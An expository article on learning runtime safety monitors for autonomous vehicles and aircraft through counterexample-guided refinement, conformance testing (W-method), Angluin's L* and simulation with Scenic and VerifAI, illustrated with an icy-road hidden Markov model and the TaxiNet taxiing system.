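# Learning safety monitors for autonomous systems by counterexample-guided refinement and conformance testing

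## What a safety monitor does and when it is correct

A safety monitor, or runtime monitor, is a program that runs alongside an autonomous system such as a car or an aircraft. It reads the system's observations (sensor readings and values other software computes from them) and outputs either a verdict, alarm or no alarm, or a numerical estimate of the risk. Engineers have traditionally built monitors from a formal statement of the conditions to watch for. In recent years, researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, have worked on learning monitors instead. A learning program proposes a monitor, a checking program searches for observation sequences on which the monitor gives the wrong verdict, and the learning program uses these counterexamples to correct it. This loop is called counterexample-guided refinement. When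 a proof of correctness is infeasible, the checking program uses a conformance test, which tries the monitor on a finite set of observation sequences.

All of this requires a definition of a wrong verdict. Defining one takes some care because the monitor never receives the system's true state.

### An aircraft on its final approach

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an autonomous aircraft that has lined up with a runway and is descending. A maintenance vehicle near the runway may cross it. The aircraft must decide whether to land or go around using only a perception module that reports the vehicle's position with some error. The model divides the approach into three distance zones, D2, D1 and D0, and gives the vehicle three positions, R, M and L. It is very risky for the vehicle to be at M when the aircraft is in D0. The module makes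 far fewer mistakes once the aircraft is in D0, but by then little time remains to act on a good reading.

A safety monitor has to predict danger early enough for the system to respond. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, base the prediction horizon, the number of time steps between the verdict and the danger it concerns, on how long the contingency plan takes. In the landing case, the plan is the go-around. In many other systems, the plan is to switch controllers, following the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, a simpler verified one is the backup, and the monitor serves as the decision module that switches between them.

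Early alarms also have drawbacks, because the reserve controller may perform worse and people who hear too many alarms start to disregard them. Torfah and colleagues therefore accept both missed dangers and false alarms, but weight missed dangers more heavily.

### Paths, traces and risk

The vocabulary here mostly follows *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026). A path is the sequence of true system states, meaning the actual positions of the aircraft and the vehicle at each step. A trace is the sequence of observations the monitor received over the same steps. With noisy sensors, one path can produce any of several traces, each with its own probability.

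A safety specification is a set of acceptable paths. For the landing, it contains the paths on which aircraft and ground traffic always keep a minimum distance apart. The risk of a path so far is the probability that its continuation breaks the specification within the prediction horizon.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which people can use a system or component without endangering safety. These conditions are usually facts about the surroundings, such as the weather, the time of day or the state of the road surface. A monitor for an ODD raises an alarm when the system is about to leave those conditions. In practice, people find out whether a condition belongs in the ODD by checking whether the system meets its specification under that condition.

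To get from observations to risk, one needs a model that connects them. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It has a finite set of states, a probability for each move from one state to the next, and a rule by which each state produces an observation. An outsider receives the observations only. The trace risk is then the probability of danger given everything observed so far, and its calculation uses Bayes' rule:

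R(τ) = Σ P(π | τ) · r(π), where P(π | τ) = P(τ | π) · P(π) / P(τ)

Here τ is the trace, the sum runs over all paths π of the same length, and r(π) is the risk at the end of the path. The result is the average risk at the ends of all paths that could have produced these readings, with each path weighted by its probability given the readings. Junges and colleagues extend the definition to models in which some moves have no known probability, such as those of the ground vehicle's driver, by taking the highest value over all the ways those moves could go.

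Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, call a trace unsafe if its risk exceeds an upper threshold and safe if its risk is below a lower one. The two thresholds may be equal. If they differ, the monitor may either raise an alarm or not on the traces in between. A monitor is correct if, on all traces up to some maximum length, it produces no missed alarms (unsafe traces on which it raises no alarm) and no false alarms (alarms on safe traces).

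That maximum length is also called a horizon, which causes confusion with the prediction horizon. The maximum length limits how much history the correctness claim covers, whereas the prediction horizon is how far ahead the monitor predicts.

### The icy road

Van der Maas and Junges illustrate their definitions with a car that is in one of three states: on dry road, on ice, or off the road. The car starts on dry road. From there it moves in one step onto ice with probability 9/10 or off the road with probability 1/10. From ice it returns to dry road with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4, or leaves the road with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays off. The sensor reports "dry" on dry road and "icy" in the other two states, so its readings do not distinguish a car on ice from one off the road. Risk is 1 off the road and 0 elsewhere, so the trace risk is the probability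 that the car is off the road now.

Two paths can produce the trace "dry, icy". The car went onto ice with probability 9/10 or off the road with probability 1/10, so the trace risk is 1/10.

A further "icy" reading leaves three possible paths:

- dry, ice, ice: 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40
- dry, ice, off the road: 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40
- dry, off the road, off the road: 1/10 × 1 = 4/40

Together, these paths have probability 22/40, which is the probability of the trace. The remaining 18/40 belongs to cars that got back onto dry road, whose third reading would be "dry". The two paths that end off the road have a total probability of 13/40. Dividing 13/40 by 22/40 gives a trace risk of 13/22, or about 0.59. The paper's first worked example misprints the path "dry, ice, ice" with the off-road state in first place, but the probability printed beside it, 9/40, is correct for a path that starts on dry road.

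With a single threshold of 0.25, "dry, icy" is safe and "dry, icy, icy" is unsafe, so the correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row. Raising it after the first icy reading would be a false alarm, and raising it only after the third would be a missed alarm.

The paper states this result for traces of up to three readings, but the rule also holds for longer ones. Only dry road produces the reading "dry", so each such reading shows where the car is, and earlier readings no longer matter. The risk then depends only on the number of icy readings since, and it keeps rising, from 1/10 to 13/22 to 61/70. Three memory states are enough (last reading dry, one icy reading, two or more), and the paper's monitor is a finite automaton, a simple state machine, with three states.

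There is a catch in the example, though. Its risk concerns the present, so an alarm may well come when the car has already left the road. Suppose the monitor has to warn one step ahead. A car on dry road now has risk 1/10, a car on ice has 1/4, and a car off the road still has 1. The same model then gives these values:

| Trace | Risk of being off the road now | Risk of being off the road now or at the next step |
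|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | 1/10 |
| dry, icy | 1/10 | 13/40 (about 0.33) |
| dry, icy, dry | 0 | 1/10 |
| dry, icy, icy | 13/22 (about 0.59) | 61/88 (about 0.69) |

With the same car, sensor and threshold of 0.25, the correct monitor now has to raise an alarm at the first icy reading. Predicting one step further ahead turned this from a false alarm into a required one, so a claim that a monitor is correct means little without a stated prediction horizon.

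### The limit that observations set

In the version without prediction, the correct monitor raises its alarm after "dry, icy, icy", even though the car is still on the road in 9 cases out of 22. After "dry, icy" it raises no alarm, even though one car in ten is in the ditch. Neither counts as an error under the definitions above, because whether a verdict is correct depends on the trace and not on where a particular car is.

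"The car is on the road" cannot be translated exactly into a rule about readings. An exact rule would be a set of traces that contains the car's trace exactly when the car is on the road. But the paths "dry, ice, ice" and "dry, off the road, off the road" produce the same trace, and only the first ends on the road. The rule is therefore wrong about one of them, whether or not the set includes that trace. No amount of data or computing power helps, because the readings don't contain the information needed to tell the two paths apart. Skurka and colleagues make the broader point that one generally cannot carry a specification over from system states to observations without losing precision.

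The landing aircraft example has the same problem, though less neatly. Junges and colleagues calculate that their model permits four states after the module reports the vehicle at R, then M, then L. In the dangerous one, the vehicle is at M and the aircraft is in the nearest zone, even though the latest report places the vehicle at L.

Skurka and colleagues call a monitor ideal if its expected error is as small as the observations allow. They measure error by the mean squared difference between the monitor's output and the risk of the true path. The output that minimizes this error is the trace risk, which is the average risk given the trace. On the icy road, the trace risk after "dry, icy, icy" is 13/22. This output has a mean squared error of about 0.24, compared with 0.41 for an output of 1 and 0.59 for an output of 0. Even this best output is wrong for every individual car, because each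 car is either on the road or off it.

A monitor is cautious if its output is never below the ideal monitor's on any trace. This property is useful when the probabilities are uncertain, but it guarantees less than the name suggests. The ideal monitor outputs 1/10 after "dry, icy", so a cautious monitor may also output 1/10, even though one car in ten will be off the road. A monitor that always outputs 1 is also cautious, but it is useless, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one among those that a real system could run.

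The limit also appears in training data. A simulator gives access to the true states, so one can label each trace by what happened to the system. Two runs may then yield identical traces with opposite labels. Torfah and colleagues describe two ways to resolve this. The conservative one labels a trace as a violation if any run that produced it was a violation. On the icy road, this would make "dry, icy" unsafe once a single simulated car slid off at the first step, and the monitor would raise an alarm at every icy reading. The other is quantitative, for instance averaging the labels over the runs. With labels of 0 and 1 and enough runs, the average would be near 1/10.

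A better set of observations does move the limit. Torfah and colleagues worked with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the runway. Their first monitor received the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. With this monitor, the simulated aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Nothing in the monitor's input distinguished that stretch from the rest of the runway. Once the input included skid marks, the learned monitor raised an alarm after ten time steps over them, and the switch to a safe controller brought the aircraft back to the centre.

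### Why anyone would learn a monitor

Torfah and colleagues learn the monitor from data, even when the specification is clear, because people usually know what the system should do but not under which conditions it will manage to do it. TaxiNet was a black box to them, and they had no information about its training images or about gaps in them. The first monitor they learned raised its alarms mainly between noon and six in the evening in clear weather, when the aircraft cast a shadow that confused the network. Under heavy cloud, with no shadow, the alarms were much rarer. Nobody could derive a condition like that from the requirement to stay near the centreline.

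A monitor cannot check the network's output directly, because in operation there is no trusted second measurement of the distance to the centreline. If there were, the aircraft would hardly need the network. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, single out this absence of ground truth at run time as a particular difficulty. The monitor therefore has to infer problems from whatever else it can observe.

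If a good HMM exists, one could skip learning and compute the trace risk during operation. The standard method, forward filtering, keeps a probability for every state and updates them all at each new reading. This is fairly efficient for an HMM, but Junges and colleagues show that it can need exponentially growing memory for models that also contain moves without known probabilities, and they offer a polynomial-time alternative. With either method, the onboard computer has to store the model and finish the calculation in time for the system to react. Van der Maas and Junges add that a monitor is safety-critical, so people need to be able to validate it. A small automaton meets both needs. The three-state monitor for the icy road contains no probabilities and does one table lookup per reading, yet within its horizon it gives the same verdicts as the full calculation. The reduced computation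 may matter less on some systems, since Torfah and colleagues remark that many AI-based controllers already use more resources than traditional embedded ones.

Junges, Seshia and Torfah point out in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* that monitors cannot always rely on a precise model of the environment. In the icy road example, suppose the car on a real road leaves a dry stretch with probability 3/10 instead of 1/10. The risk after "dry, icy" is then 0.3, which is above the threshold, so the monitor that waits for a second icy reading misses an alarm. This happens even though the proof that the monitor is correct for the original model is still valid. One response is to use an interval HMM, which gives the probabilities as ranges, and to assume the worst value in each range.

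To learn the automaton, the learner must find out whether particular traces should raise an alarm (membership queries) and whether a proposed monitor is correct as a whole (equivalence queries). In the icy road example, answering a membership query takes a few lines of arithmetic, but answering an equivalence query is much harder because the number of traces can grow exponentially with their length.

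## Learning from counterexamples and testing against a specification, 1970s to 2017

Equivalence queries raise a question that engineers already faced in conformance testing, which checks whether a finished device follows its design, for example that of a communication protocol. The engineers cannot open the device, so they can only feed it inputs and compare its outputs with those of the design. Monitor learning took its tests from this field, and its method for building a monitor from the answers comes from a 1987 algorithm for learning automata.

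### Testing a black box against a known automaton

No finite set of tests can prove that a device conforms to its design. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, a device can follow the design for as many inputs as the longest test contains and then deviate. Every guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about which faulty devices are possible. The classic assumption is that the device has at most a given number of internal states. Edward Moore and Frederick Hennie worked with this assumption in the 1950s and 1960s, but their test sets grew exponentially. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found the method now called the W-method. Its test sets grow only polynomially with the size of the design if the number of extra states the device may have is fixed.

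The icy-road monitor, which raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row, is a small example. Here d stands for a dry reading and i for an icy one. Every trace in the icy-road model starts with a dry reading, so the words below omit it, and "ii" stands for the trace "dry, icy, icy". The monitor has three states, and the alarm is on only in the state for two or more icy readings. Suppose an engineer has rebuilt this monitor on another chip and wants to test the copy.

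The W-method needs two sets of words. The state cover, C, contains a word that leads to each state: here the empty word, i and ii. The characterisation set, W, contains words that tell the states apart: here the empty word and i. The empty word, which means looking at the verdict without a further reading, separates the alarm state from the other two. A further icy reading separates those two from each other, since it turns the alarm on after one icy reading but not after a dry one. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the test set as

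T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

Σ is the alphabet (d and i), Σ^(≤m) is the set of words of at most m letters, the dots join words, and k is the number of extra states the tester wants to allow for. Each test goes to a known state, adds up to k+1 arbitrary letters, and then identifies the state it has reached.

For the icy-road monitor and k = 0, this gives eleven different words. The monitor outputs a verdict after every reading, so each test also covers all its prefixes, and the four runs di, idi, iidi and iiii cover all eleven words.

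Passing these tests proves something about the infinitely many other words because the tests reach every state of the black box, provided it has at most k more states than the design. If the black box passes, it responds to W after the words in C in as many different ways as the design does, so the words in C lead to at least as many different states as the design has. At most k states remain. Allowing one more letter after the words in C reaches at least one new state each time, until none are left, so the words in C followed by at most k letters reach every state.

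Take one of these words, u, and add one more letter, a. Some word v, also made of a word in C followed by at most k letters, takes the black box to the same state as ua. The test set contains both ua and v, each followed by the words in W. Since the black box passed, the design responds to W the same way after ua as after v. W separates all the design's states, so ua and v also take the design to the same state. One can therefore shorten a word of any length, letter by letter, to a word in the test set that takes each machine to the same state as the original word, and the two machines' outputs agree on that shorter word.

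The tests cannot check the bound on the number of states. For example, a faulty copy that ignores the first icy reading after two dry ones in a row needs four states, one more than the design. It passes all four runs but raises no alarm on the trace "dry, dry, icy, icy". With k = 1, the test set grows to eight runs, including dii, which exposes the fault.

With k = 2 there would be sixteen runs. Each additional extra state makes the arbitrary middle part one letter longer, which multiplies the number of tests by about the size of the alphabet. With a two-letter alphabet the number only doubles, which is manageable. But *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) uses benchmark monitors with up to 325 different readings, and with that many readings, two extra states multiply the number of tests by more than 100,000.

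The assumption that the black box has only a few extra states is also hard to believe because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out, adding a single yes/no variable to a program can double its number of states. They keep the tests but change the assumption. The proof above used the bound only to conclude that every state of the black box lies within k letters of the words in C, so they assume this directly, however many states there are. One of their examples is a model of a TCP server, the program that handles internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the old guarantee covers machines with up to 57 states, while the new one covers some machines with as many as 9,309. The new guarantee holds for the W-method and several of its descendants, but Vaandrager and Melse found counterexamples for three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH.

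Engineers can defend this assumption more easily, because they can at least argue about whether a fault would show up within a few steps of a familiar situation. But some faults won't show up at any practical value of k, such as a counter in the copy that overflows after 256 icy readings.

### Angluin's L*, run on the icy road

Conformance testing starts from an existing design. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) constructs an automaton when there is no design, using two kinds of queries. Membership queries ask whether a single word belongs to the target language, and equivalence queries ask whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that language. The answer to an equivalence query is either yes or a counterexample, which is a word the proposed automaton classifies incorrectly.

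L* keeps the answers in a table. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, describe it using access words, which lead to the states found so far, and test words, which distinguish these states. The table has a row for each access word and for each access word extended by one letter, and a column for each test word. The learner may propose an automaton once every access word has a different row and every extended word has the same row as some access word.

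In the icy road example, L* starts with the empty word as its only access word and its only test word. It makes membership queries for the empty word, d and i, and the answer to all three is "no alarm". Because these answers don't distinguish d or i from the empty word, the first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that never raises an alarm. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "icy, icy", on which this monitor misses an alarm.

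The learner now adds i, the end of the counterexample, to the test words. This changes the row for i, because an icy reading followed by another should raise an alarm, whereas the empty word followed by one should not. So i becomes an access word, and its extensions id and ii enter the table. The row for ii matches neither existing access word, so ii becomes the third one, which brings in iid and iii. Both of these match rows already there, and the table is complete:

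| Word | Verdict after the word | Verdict after the word and one more icy reading |
|---|---|---|
| empty (access word) | no alarm | no alarm |
| i (access word) | no alarm | alarm |
| ii (access word) | alarm | alarm |
| d | no alarm | no alarm |
| id | no alarm | no alarm |
| iid | no alarm | no alarm |
| iii | alarm | alarm |

The three access words are the states of the new hypothesis, and the other rows give the moves. The row for iid, for instance, equals the row for the empty word, so a dry reading in the alarm state leads back to the start. This is the correct monitor, and the second equivalence query returns yes. (Angluin's original version adds the beginnings of the counterexample to the access words instead, and here it arrives at the same table.)

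The table contains eleven different words, the same ones that the W-method produces for k = 0. The access words serve as the state cover, and the test words as the characterisation set. A completed table therefore already rules out every other automaton that has no more states than the hypothesis. An equivalence query adds information about larger automata, which takes the most work to obtain.

Learning can also take many membership queries. L#, a 2022 successor of L*, needs a number at most proportional to |Σ|·n² + n·log m, where n is the number of states, |Σ| the size of the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. The monitors that Kruger and colleagues use have 21 to 75 states and alphabets of 18 to 325 readings. With 75 states and 325 readings, the first term is about 1.8 million. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so there are always fewer counterexamples than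 states.

Most of those queries concern things that cannot happen. Their example is a car that teleports. If no car can jump from one position to another, the monitor's output after such a jump, or after any continuation of it, does not matter. They give the learner a second automaton that recognises the possible traces, and the learner skips all others. For a monitor, this automaton can be extracted from the hidden Markov model (HMM). In the icy road example, the only impossible traces are those that start with "icy", and omitting the first reading, as above, has the same effect on a small scale.

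The reduction in input symbols is large, most clearly for a 115-state model of industrial control software. With complete knowledge of the error-producing inputs, the learner needed 8,368 input symbols on average, including tests. Within a limit of a million symbols, ordinary L# found 27 of the states, and a version that only stops each query at the first error found 73.

The knowledge must be correct, though. Kruger and colleagues also tested flawed descriptions of the possible inputs on models of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The version of the algorithm that treats every claim that an input leads to an error as true learned a wrong model in 55.6% of runs with deliberately altered descriptions and 87.1% of runs with descriptions inferred from logs. It did not detect that anything was wrong in either case. A monitor would have the equivalent problem if its HMM excluded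 a sequence of readings that the real sensor sometimes produces.

### Black-box checking: tests in place of the equivalence query

Angluin's algorithm assumes that something can answer equivalence queries, but nothing can do so for a device that nobody can open. In 1999, Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed a workaround called black-box checking, which tests the hypothesis against the device and uses any failed test as the counterexample.

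On the icy road this works at once. The first hypothesis has one state, so the W-method with k = 1 tests all words of up to two readings, including ii, which refutes the hypothesis. But suppose the rule were "alarm after ten icy readings in a row". The first hypothesis would be the same, and the only word of up to ten readings that refutes it would be ten icy ones. An exhaustive test would need 1,024 runs of ten readings, and a random run of ten would have one chance in 1,024 of being the right one. With ten possible readings instead of two, the chance would be one in ten billion. Moore had already described machines like this and compared them to combination locks.

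Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis were after violations of a safety rule more than a complete model, and their loop uses the rule to guide the search. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, describe the steps:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis about the device from its responses.
2. A model checker, a program that examines all behaviours of a model, looks for one that breaks the rule.
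3. If it finds one, the loop runs the same inputs on the device. If the device breaks the rule too, the loop has found a real violation. If it doesn't, the hypothesis was wrong, and the run becomes a counterexample for the learner.
4. If the model checker finds no violation, conformance tests compare the hypothesis with the device. A failed test goes back to the learner. If all tests pass, the loop ends with the result that it found no evidence of a violation.

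Many later projects ran the model checker only once, on the final model. Pellen and colleagues compared this with checking every hypothesis, using 77 models of protocol implementations and embedded controllers. Where the learner could obtain the full model, checking every hypothesis exposed violations with an average of 3.4% as many queries. Most of the reduction was in conformance tests, of which this method needed only 1.9%, compared with 27.2% of the learning queries. A crude model is often enough to find a fault. Hypotheses with about 29 states showed that one controller with 3,966 states violates 5 of its 17 rules. Across the set of industrial controllers that includes this one, the method found 94% of the safety violations even though it could not learn every model completely.

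They also compared the loop with a plain tester, which derives its tests from the safety rule alone and does no learning. To find the same faults, black-box checking needed 260 queries on average and the plain tester needed 1,498 tests. Even when the plain tester was allowed ten times as many tests as black-box checking had used queries, it found violations of only about 70% of the rules that black-box checking had shown to be violated, and it found most of those in only some of its repeated runs. Some of the systems have up to 200 inputs, so test sets like those of the W-method are feasible only up to k = 2.

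These figures usually leave out the last round of testing. The experiments ran on simulated devices whose correct models the researchers already had, so the program could skip that round once the hypothesis was correct. Kruger and colleagues did the same and call it standard practice. It makes sense for comparing algorithms, because the last round can be made as long as one likes. But a user with a real device never learns that the hypothesis has become correct and has to decide when to stop testing. The published figures measure how fast a loop arrives at the right model, but not how much testing would justify confidence in it.

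### Refining an abstraction

Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Somesh Jha, Yuan Lu and Helmut Veith introduced counterexample-guided abstraction refinement in 2000 for cases where a model of the system exists but is too large for a model checker. Their method merges states into groups and checks the smaller model made of these groups. One group can move to another whenever at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second. The smaller model therefore allows everything the system can do, and usually more. If the smaller model has no path to a dangerous state, neither does the system.

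If it does contain one, the path may be spurious, meaning that the real system cannot follow it. For example, suppose a car always brakes before a junction, but a coarse model records only the car's position. The coarse model groups slow and fast cars near the junction together. Because a fast car can collide with crossing traffic, the coarse model contains the path "far, near, collision". The full model has no such path, because the car is always slow when it reaches the junction.

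The method splits the group of states where the path breaks off. Here that group is "near the junction", which contains a slow state that the car can reach and a fast state from which the dangerous move starts. The method separates the two by also recording the speed, then checks again. A finite system allows only finitely many splits, so the process ends with either a proof of safety or a real path to danger.

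Black-box checking also tries out a suspicious path on the real system, but finding no path to danger in its learned model does not prove the system safe. A merged model can give that proof because merging states can only add behaviours. A learned model may also lack behaviours that the system has, so the loop goes on to conformance tests.

### Synthesis from counterexamples

Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed counterexample-guided inductive synthesis in the mid-2000s to complete partial programs. It produces a program, whereas abstraction refinement produces a proof. A synthesizer fills in the blanks to fit all the examples so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the completed program is wrong. If the verifier finds one, it adds that input to the examples and the synthesizer tries again.

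The icy-road monitor could also be synthesized this way. Suppose the partial program is "raise an alarm after __ icy readings in a row", where the blank is a number from 1 to 10, and the verifier compares the trace risk with the threshold. If the synthesizer first tries 1, the verifier returns "dry, icy", on which the program raises a false alarm. If the synthesizer then tries 5, the verifier returns "dry, icy, icy", on which the program misses an alarm. This second trace also rules out every other number above 2, so only 2 is left. The search is short because the template already specifies that the alarm depends on the number of consecutive icy readings, which L* had to learn without a template.

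The synthesizer has to keep its earlier examples. If it kept only the latest one, then after "dry, icy, icy" it might try 1 again, receive "dry, icy", go back to 5 and never finish. *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghosh, 2019) describes this oscillation for programs that compute control strategies. Keeping every counterexample, however, makes the synthesizer's optimization problem larger in each round.

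*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015; journal version 2017) puts L* and inductive synthesis into one framework, oracle-guided inductive synthesis. A learner sends queries to an oracle, which is any program or person able to answer them, and the types of query allowed define the method. L* uses membership and equivalence queries, while standard inductive synthesis uses requests for positive examples and what Jha and Seshia call counterexample queries.

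A counterexample query is weaker than an equivalence query. If an equivalence query returns no counterexample, the candidate is guaranteed to be correct, whereas a counterexample query may return none because the oracle failed to find one. Conformance tests can answer only counterexample queries, unless one accepts an assumption such as the W-method's bound on the number of states. L* with tests is therefore a different procedure from the one Angluin proved correct, even if the learning program is identical.

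The framework also has a query for when checking a candidate takes a lot of work. The learner asks for a second candidate that fits all the examples so far, together with an input on which the two differ. A membership query about this input then rules out at least one of the two candidates. The learner needs the full check only when a single candidate remains.

Much of the theory concerns the kind of counterexample an oracle returns. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner with unlimited memory can synthesize the same classes of programs from arbitrary counterexamples as from the shortest ones. It can synthesize fewer classes if every counterexample has to be shorter than some positive example it has already seen. They take this restriction from engineers who simulate a system only for as long as its known good runs last. With limited memory, the restriction also lets the learner synthesize some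 classes that it cannot synthesize from arbitrary counterexamples.

These results concern whether the learner ever settles on a correct program in an infinite class, not how quickly it does so. For finite classes, Jha and Seshia show that the number of counterexamples needed to reach an arbitrary program is at least the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a well-informed teacher would need to single out any program in the class. For the template with one blank, the teaching dimension is two. The two examples are the longest run of icy readings that should not raise an alarm and the shortest run that should.

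### What monitor learning borrows

A monitor that outputs alarm or no alarm is an automaton over readings, so L* and the W-method apply to it with little change. The theory for monitors that output a risk value is newer. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to automata that assign a number to each word, but they work out the case of integer weights, not probabilities.

The assumption that the oracle's answers are correct causes more trouble. Jha and Seshia make it throughout, and L* never repeats a query whose answer is already in its table. Suppose a simulator answers the membership query for "dry, icy" by reporting whether the car is off the road in the first run that produces this trace. One time in ten, the answer will be "alarm", and L* would record it as a fact and add a state to fit it. The answer has to come from the trace risk, either calculated from a model or estimated from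 many runs.

Estimating it also takes care. Dengler and colleagues, who learn automata with random delays, found that repeating every query many times wastes most of the effort on the first few steps, because each repetition restarts the system and goes through those steps again. Learning a monitor this way would produce plenty of data on how drives begin but little on the long traces that precede most alarms.

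The counterexamples in monitor learning are mostly like those in synthesis. For example, the monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on the trace "dry, icy, icy", so the counterexample is real rather than spurious, and changing the monitor corrects the error. The name counterexample-guided refinement recalls Clarke's method, but the loop is closer to synthesis, since it revises the monitor until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

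The resemblance to abstraction refinement is closer when two runs produce the same trace but end differently, as with the car on ice and the car in the ditch. The sensor has merged two states, just as the coarse model of the junction merged slow and fast cars. Changing the verdict doesn't help. Clarke and his colleagues could split a group whenever they wanted because they had the full model, but a monitor can separate the runs only if it receives another observation on which they differ, such as the skid marks that Torfah and colleagues added for TaxiNet.

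## Monitors for operational design domains, learned in simulation from 2022

In the TaxiNet project, the researchers themselves noticed that their first monitor failed near the skid marks, and they added the missing observation by hand. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents a framework that automates the search for a monitor's errors. It combines counterexample-guided refinement with conformance testing to learn monitors for an operational design domain (ODD). Torfah and Seshia developed the framework with Carol Xie, Sebastian Junges and Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, and tried it on an autonomous driving case study. The framework can correct the monitor's rule, but people still have to choose which observations the monitor uses.

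### What the monitor should compute

The framework treats the system as a black box, known only through the paths it produces. The specification φ concerns the whole vehicle, so an error by the perception network counts only if it causes the vehicle to violate φ. A function obs turns each path into the trace that the monitor receives, and d is the prediction horizon.

Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis that Junges supervised at Radboud University, restates the framework's definitions. The ODD is a set of traces:

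ODD = { σ : τ·τ′ ∈ φ for every path τ with obs(τ) = σ and every continuation τ′ of d steps }

A trace belongs to the ODD if every path that could have produced it stays safe for another d steps, however it continues. (The formula in the thesis also counts continuations that the system could never follow, but it makes more sense to leave them out.) A perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly the traces outside the ODD.

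Such a monitor would be of little use on the icy road. With a horizon of one step, the trace "dry" is outside the ODD because one car in ten leaves the road at the next step. Every other trace is also outside the ODD, so a perfect monitor would raise the alarm at every step. Cluitmans makes the same point with a trace on which only 0.1% of the continuations end badly. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2025), Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, including Torfah and Seshia, expect a monitor of this kind to reject most traces in practice.

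They therefore replace the definition with an optimization problem. The user fixes a class of permitted monitors, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, and a cost for each type of error. The learner then looks for the monitor M in that class that minimizes

cost₁(safe runs on which M raises an alarm) + cost₂(unsafe runs on which M raises none)

The penalties for false and missed alarms replace the risk threshold in the earlier definitions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed alarm. On a trace with risk r, the average penalty is 3r for staying silent and 1 − r for raising the alarm, so the alarm is the better choice when r is above 1/4, the same threshold of 0.25 used for the icy road. Here, though, nobody has to calculate r, because the learner only needs the outcomes of the runs.

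### Scenic and VerifAI

The runs come from a simulator, and Scenic is a programming language for specifying which situations to simulate. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the objects in them. The program that Torfah and colleagues used for TaxiNet is about ten lines long. It draws a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., makes it rain in a third of the runs and only under the heavier cloud types, and places the aircraft anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and at an angle of up to 30 degrees.

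The open-source toolkit VerifAI runs the experiments. It picks a point from the space that the Scenic program defines, passes it to a simulator, and scores the resulting run against the specification. It searches over features such as time of day and cloud type rather than camera pixels, so the search space has far fewer dimensions and people can describe any failure it finds.

The score is a number instead of a yes or no. The TaxiNet specification, written in metric temporal logic, a formal language for timed requirements, required the aircraft to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. An aircraft that afterwards strays by at most 1 metre passes with 1.5 metres to spare, and one that strays by 2.4 metres with only 0.1. Some of VerifAI's search methods use earlier scores to move towards situations where failure is more likely, an approach called falsification.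 Others spread their samples evenly over the space.

The failures can also be used to repair the network instead of to build a monitor. In an earlier project, researchers used VerifAI to find TaxiNet's failures, then retrained the network on synthetic images from the conditions where the aircraft's shadow had caused errors. This removed the effect of the shadows.

### From runs to training examples

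The first step is to reduce each run to the data the monitor may use. Torfah and colleagues drop even some observations that would be available on board. The TaxiNet monitor does not use the camera images or the network's output, because their reliability is in doubt. But it can use values calculated from several readings, such as the recent change in the aircraft's heading.

The second step cuts each run into short overlapping windows, because a monitor trained on whole runs might depend on how the simulation started or on events too old to matter. Each window gets a label based on what happened later in the same run. For TaxiNet, the program skipped the five time steps after the window, to allow for the prediction horizon, and checked the next ten. It labelled the window safe if the specification held in at least eight of those ten, so that brief deviations did not count. Torfah and colleagues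 labelled windows from 500 simulations this way and fitted decision trees to them.

L* would be hard to use here. Even with coarse categories (16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, skid marks or none), a single TaxiNet reading can take 6,144 values. For a monitor with only three states, the first term in the bound for L# is about 55,000 membership queries. Each query would require a simulation that produces one particular trace, and in general the only way to get that trace is to rerun the simulator until it appears. Torfah and colleagues mention exceptions, such as a car whose observations are its own throttle and steering, since the learner can set those directly.

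### The loop

The 2022 framework samples runs instead of asking for particular traces. In Cluitmans's description, it works as follows:

1. Scenic generates scenarios, and the simulator runs the system in them.
2. A program labels the traces according to the specification.
3. A learning algorithm fits a candidate monitor to the labelled traces.
4. A tester applies the candidate to new runs and compares its alarms with what the specification says about those runs.
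5. The traces that the candidate got wrong, both missed alarms and false alarms, go into the training data with their correct labels. The loop returns to step 3 and ends when the monitor meets a quality requirement set in advance.

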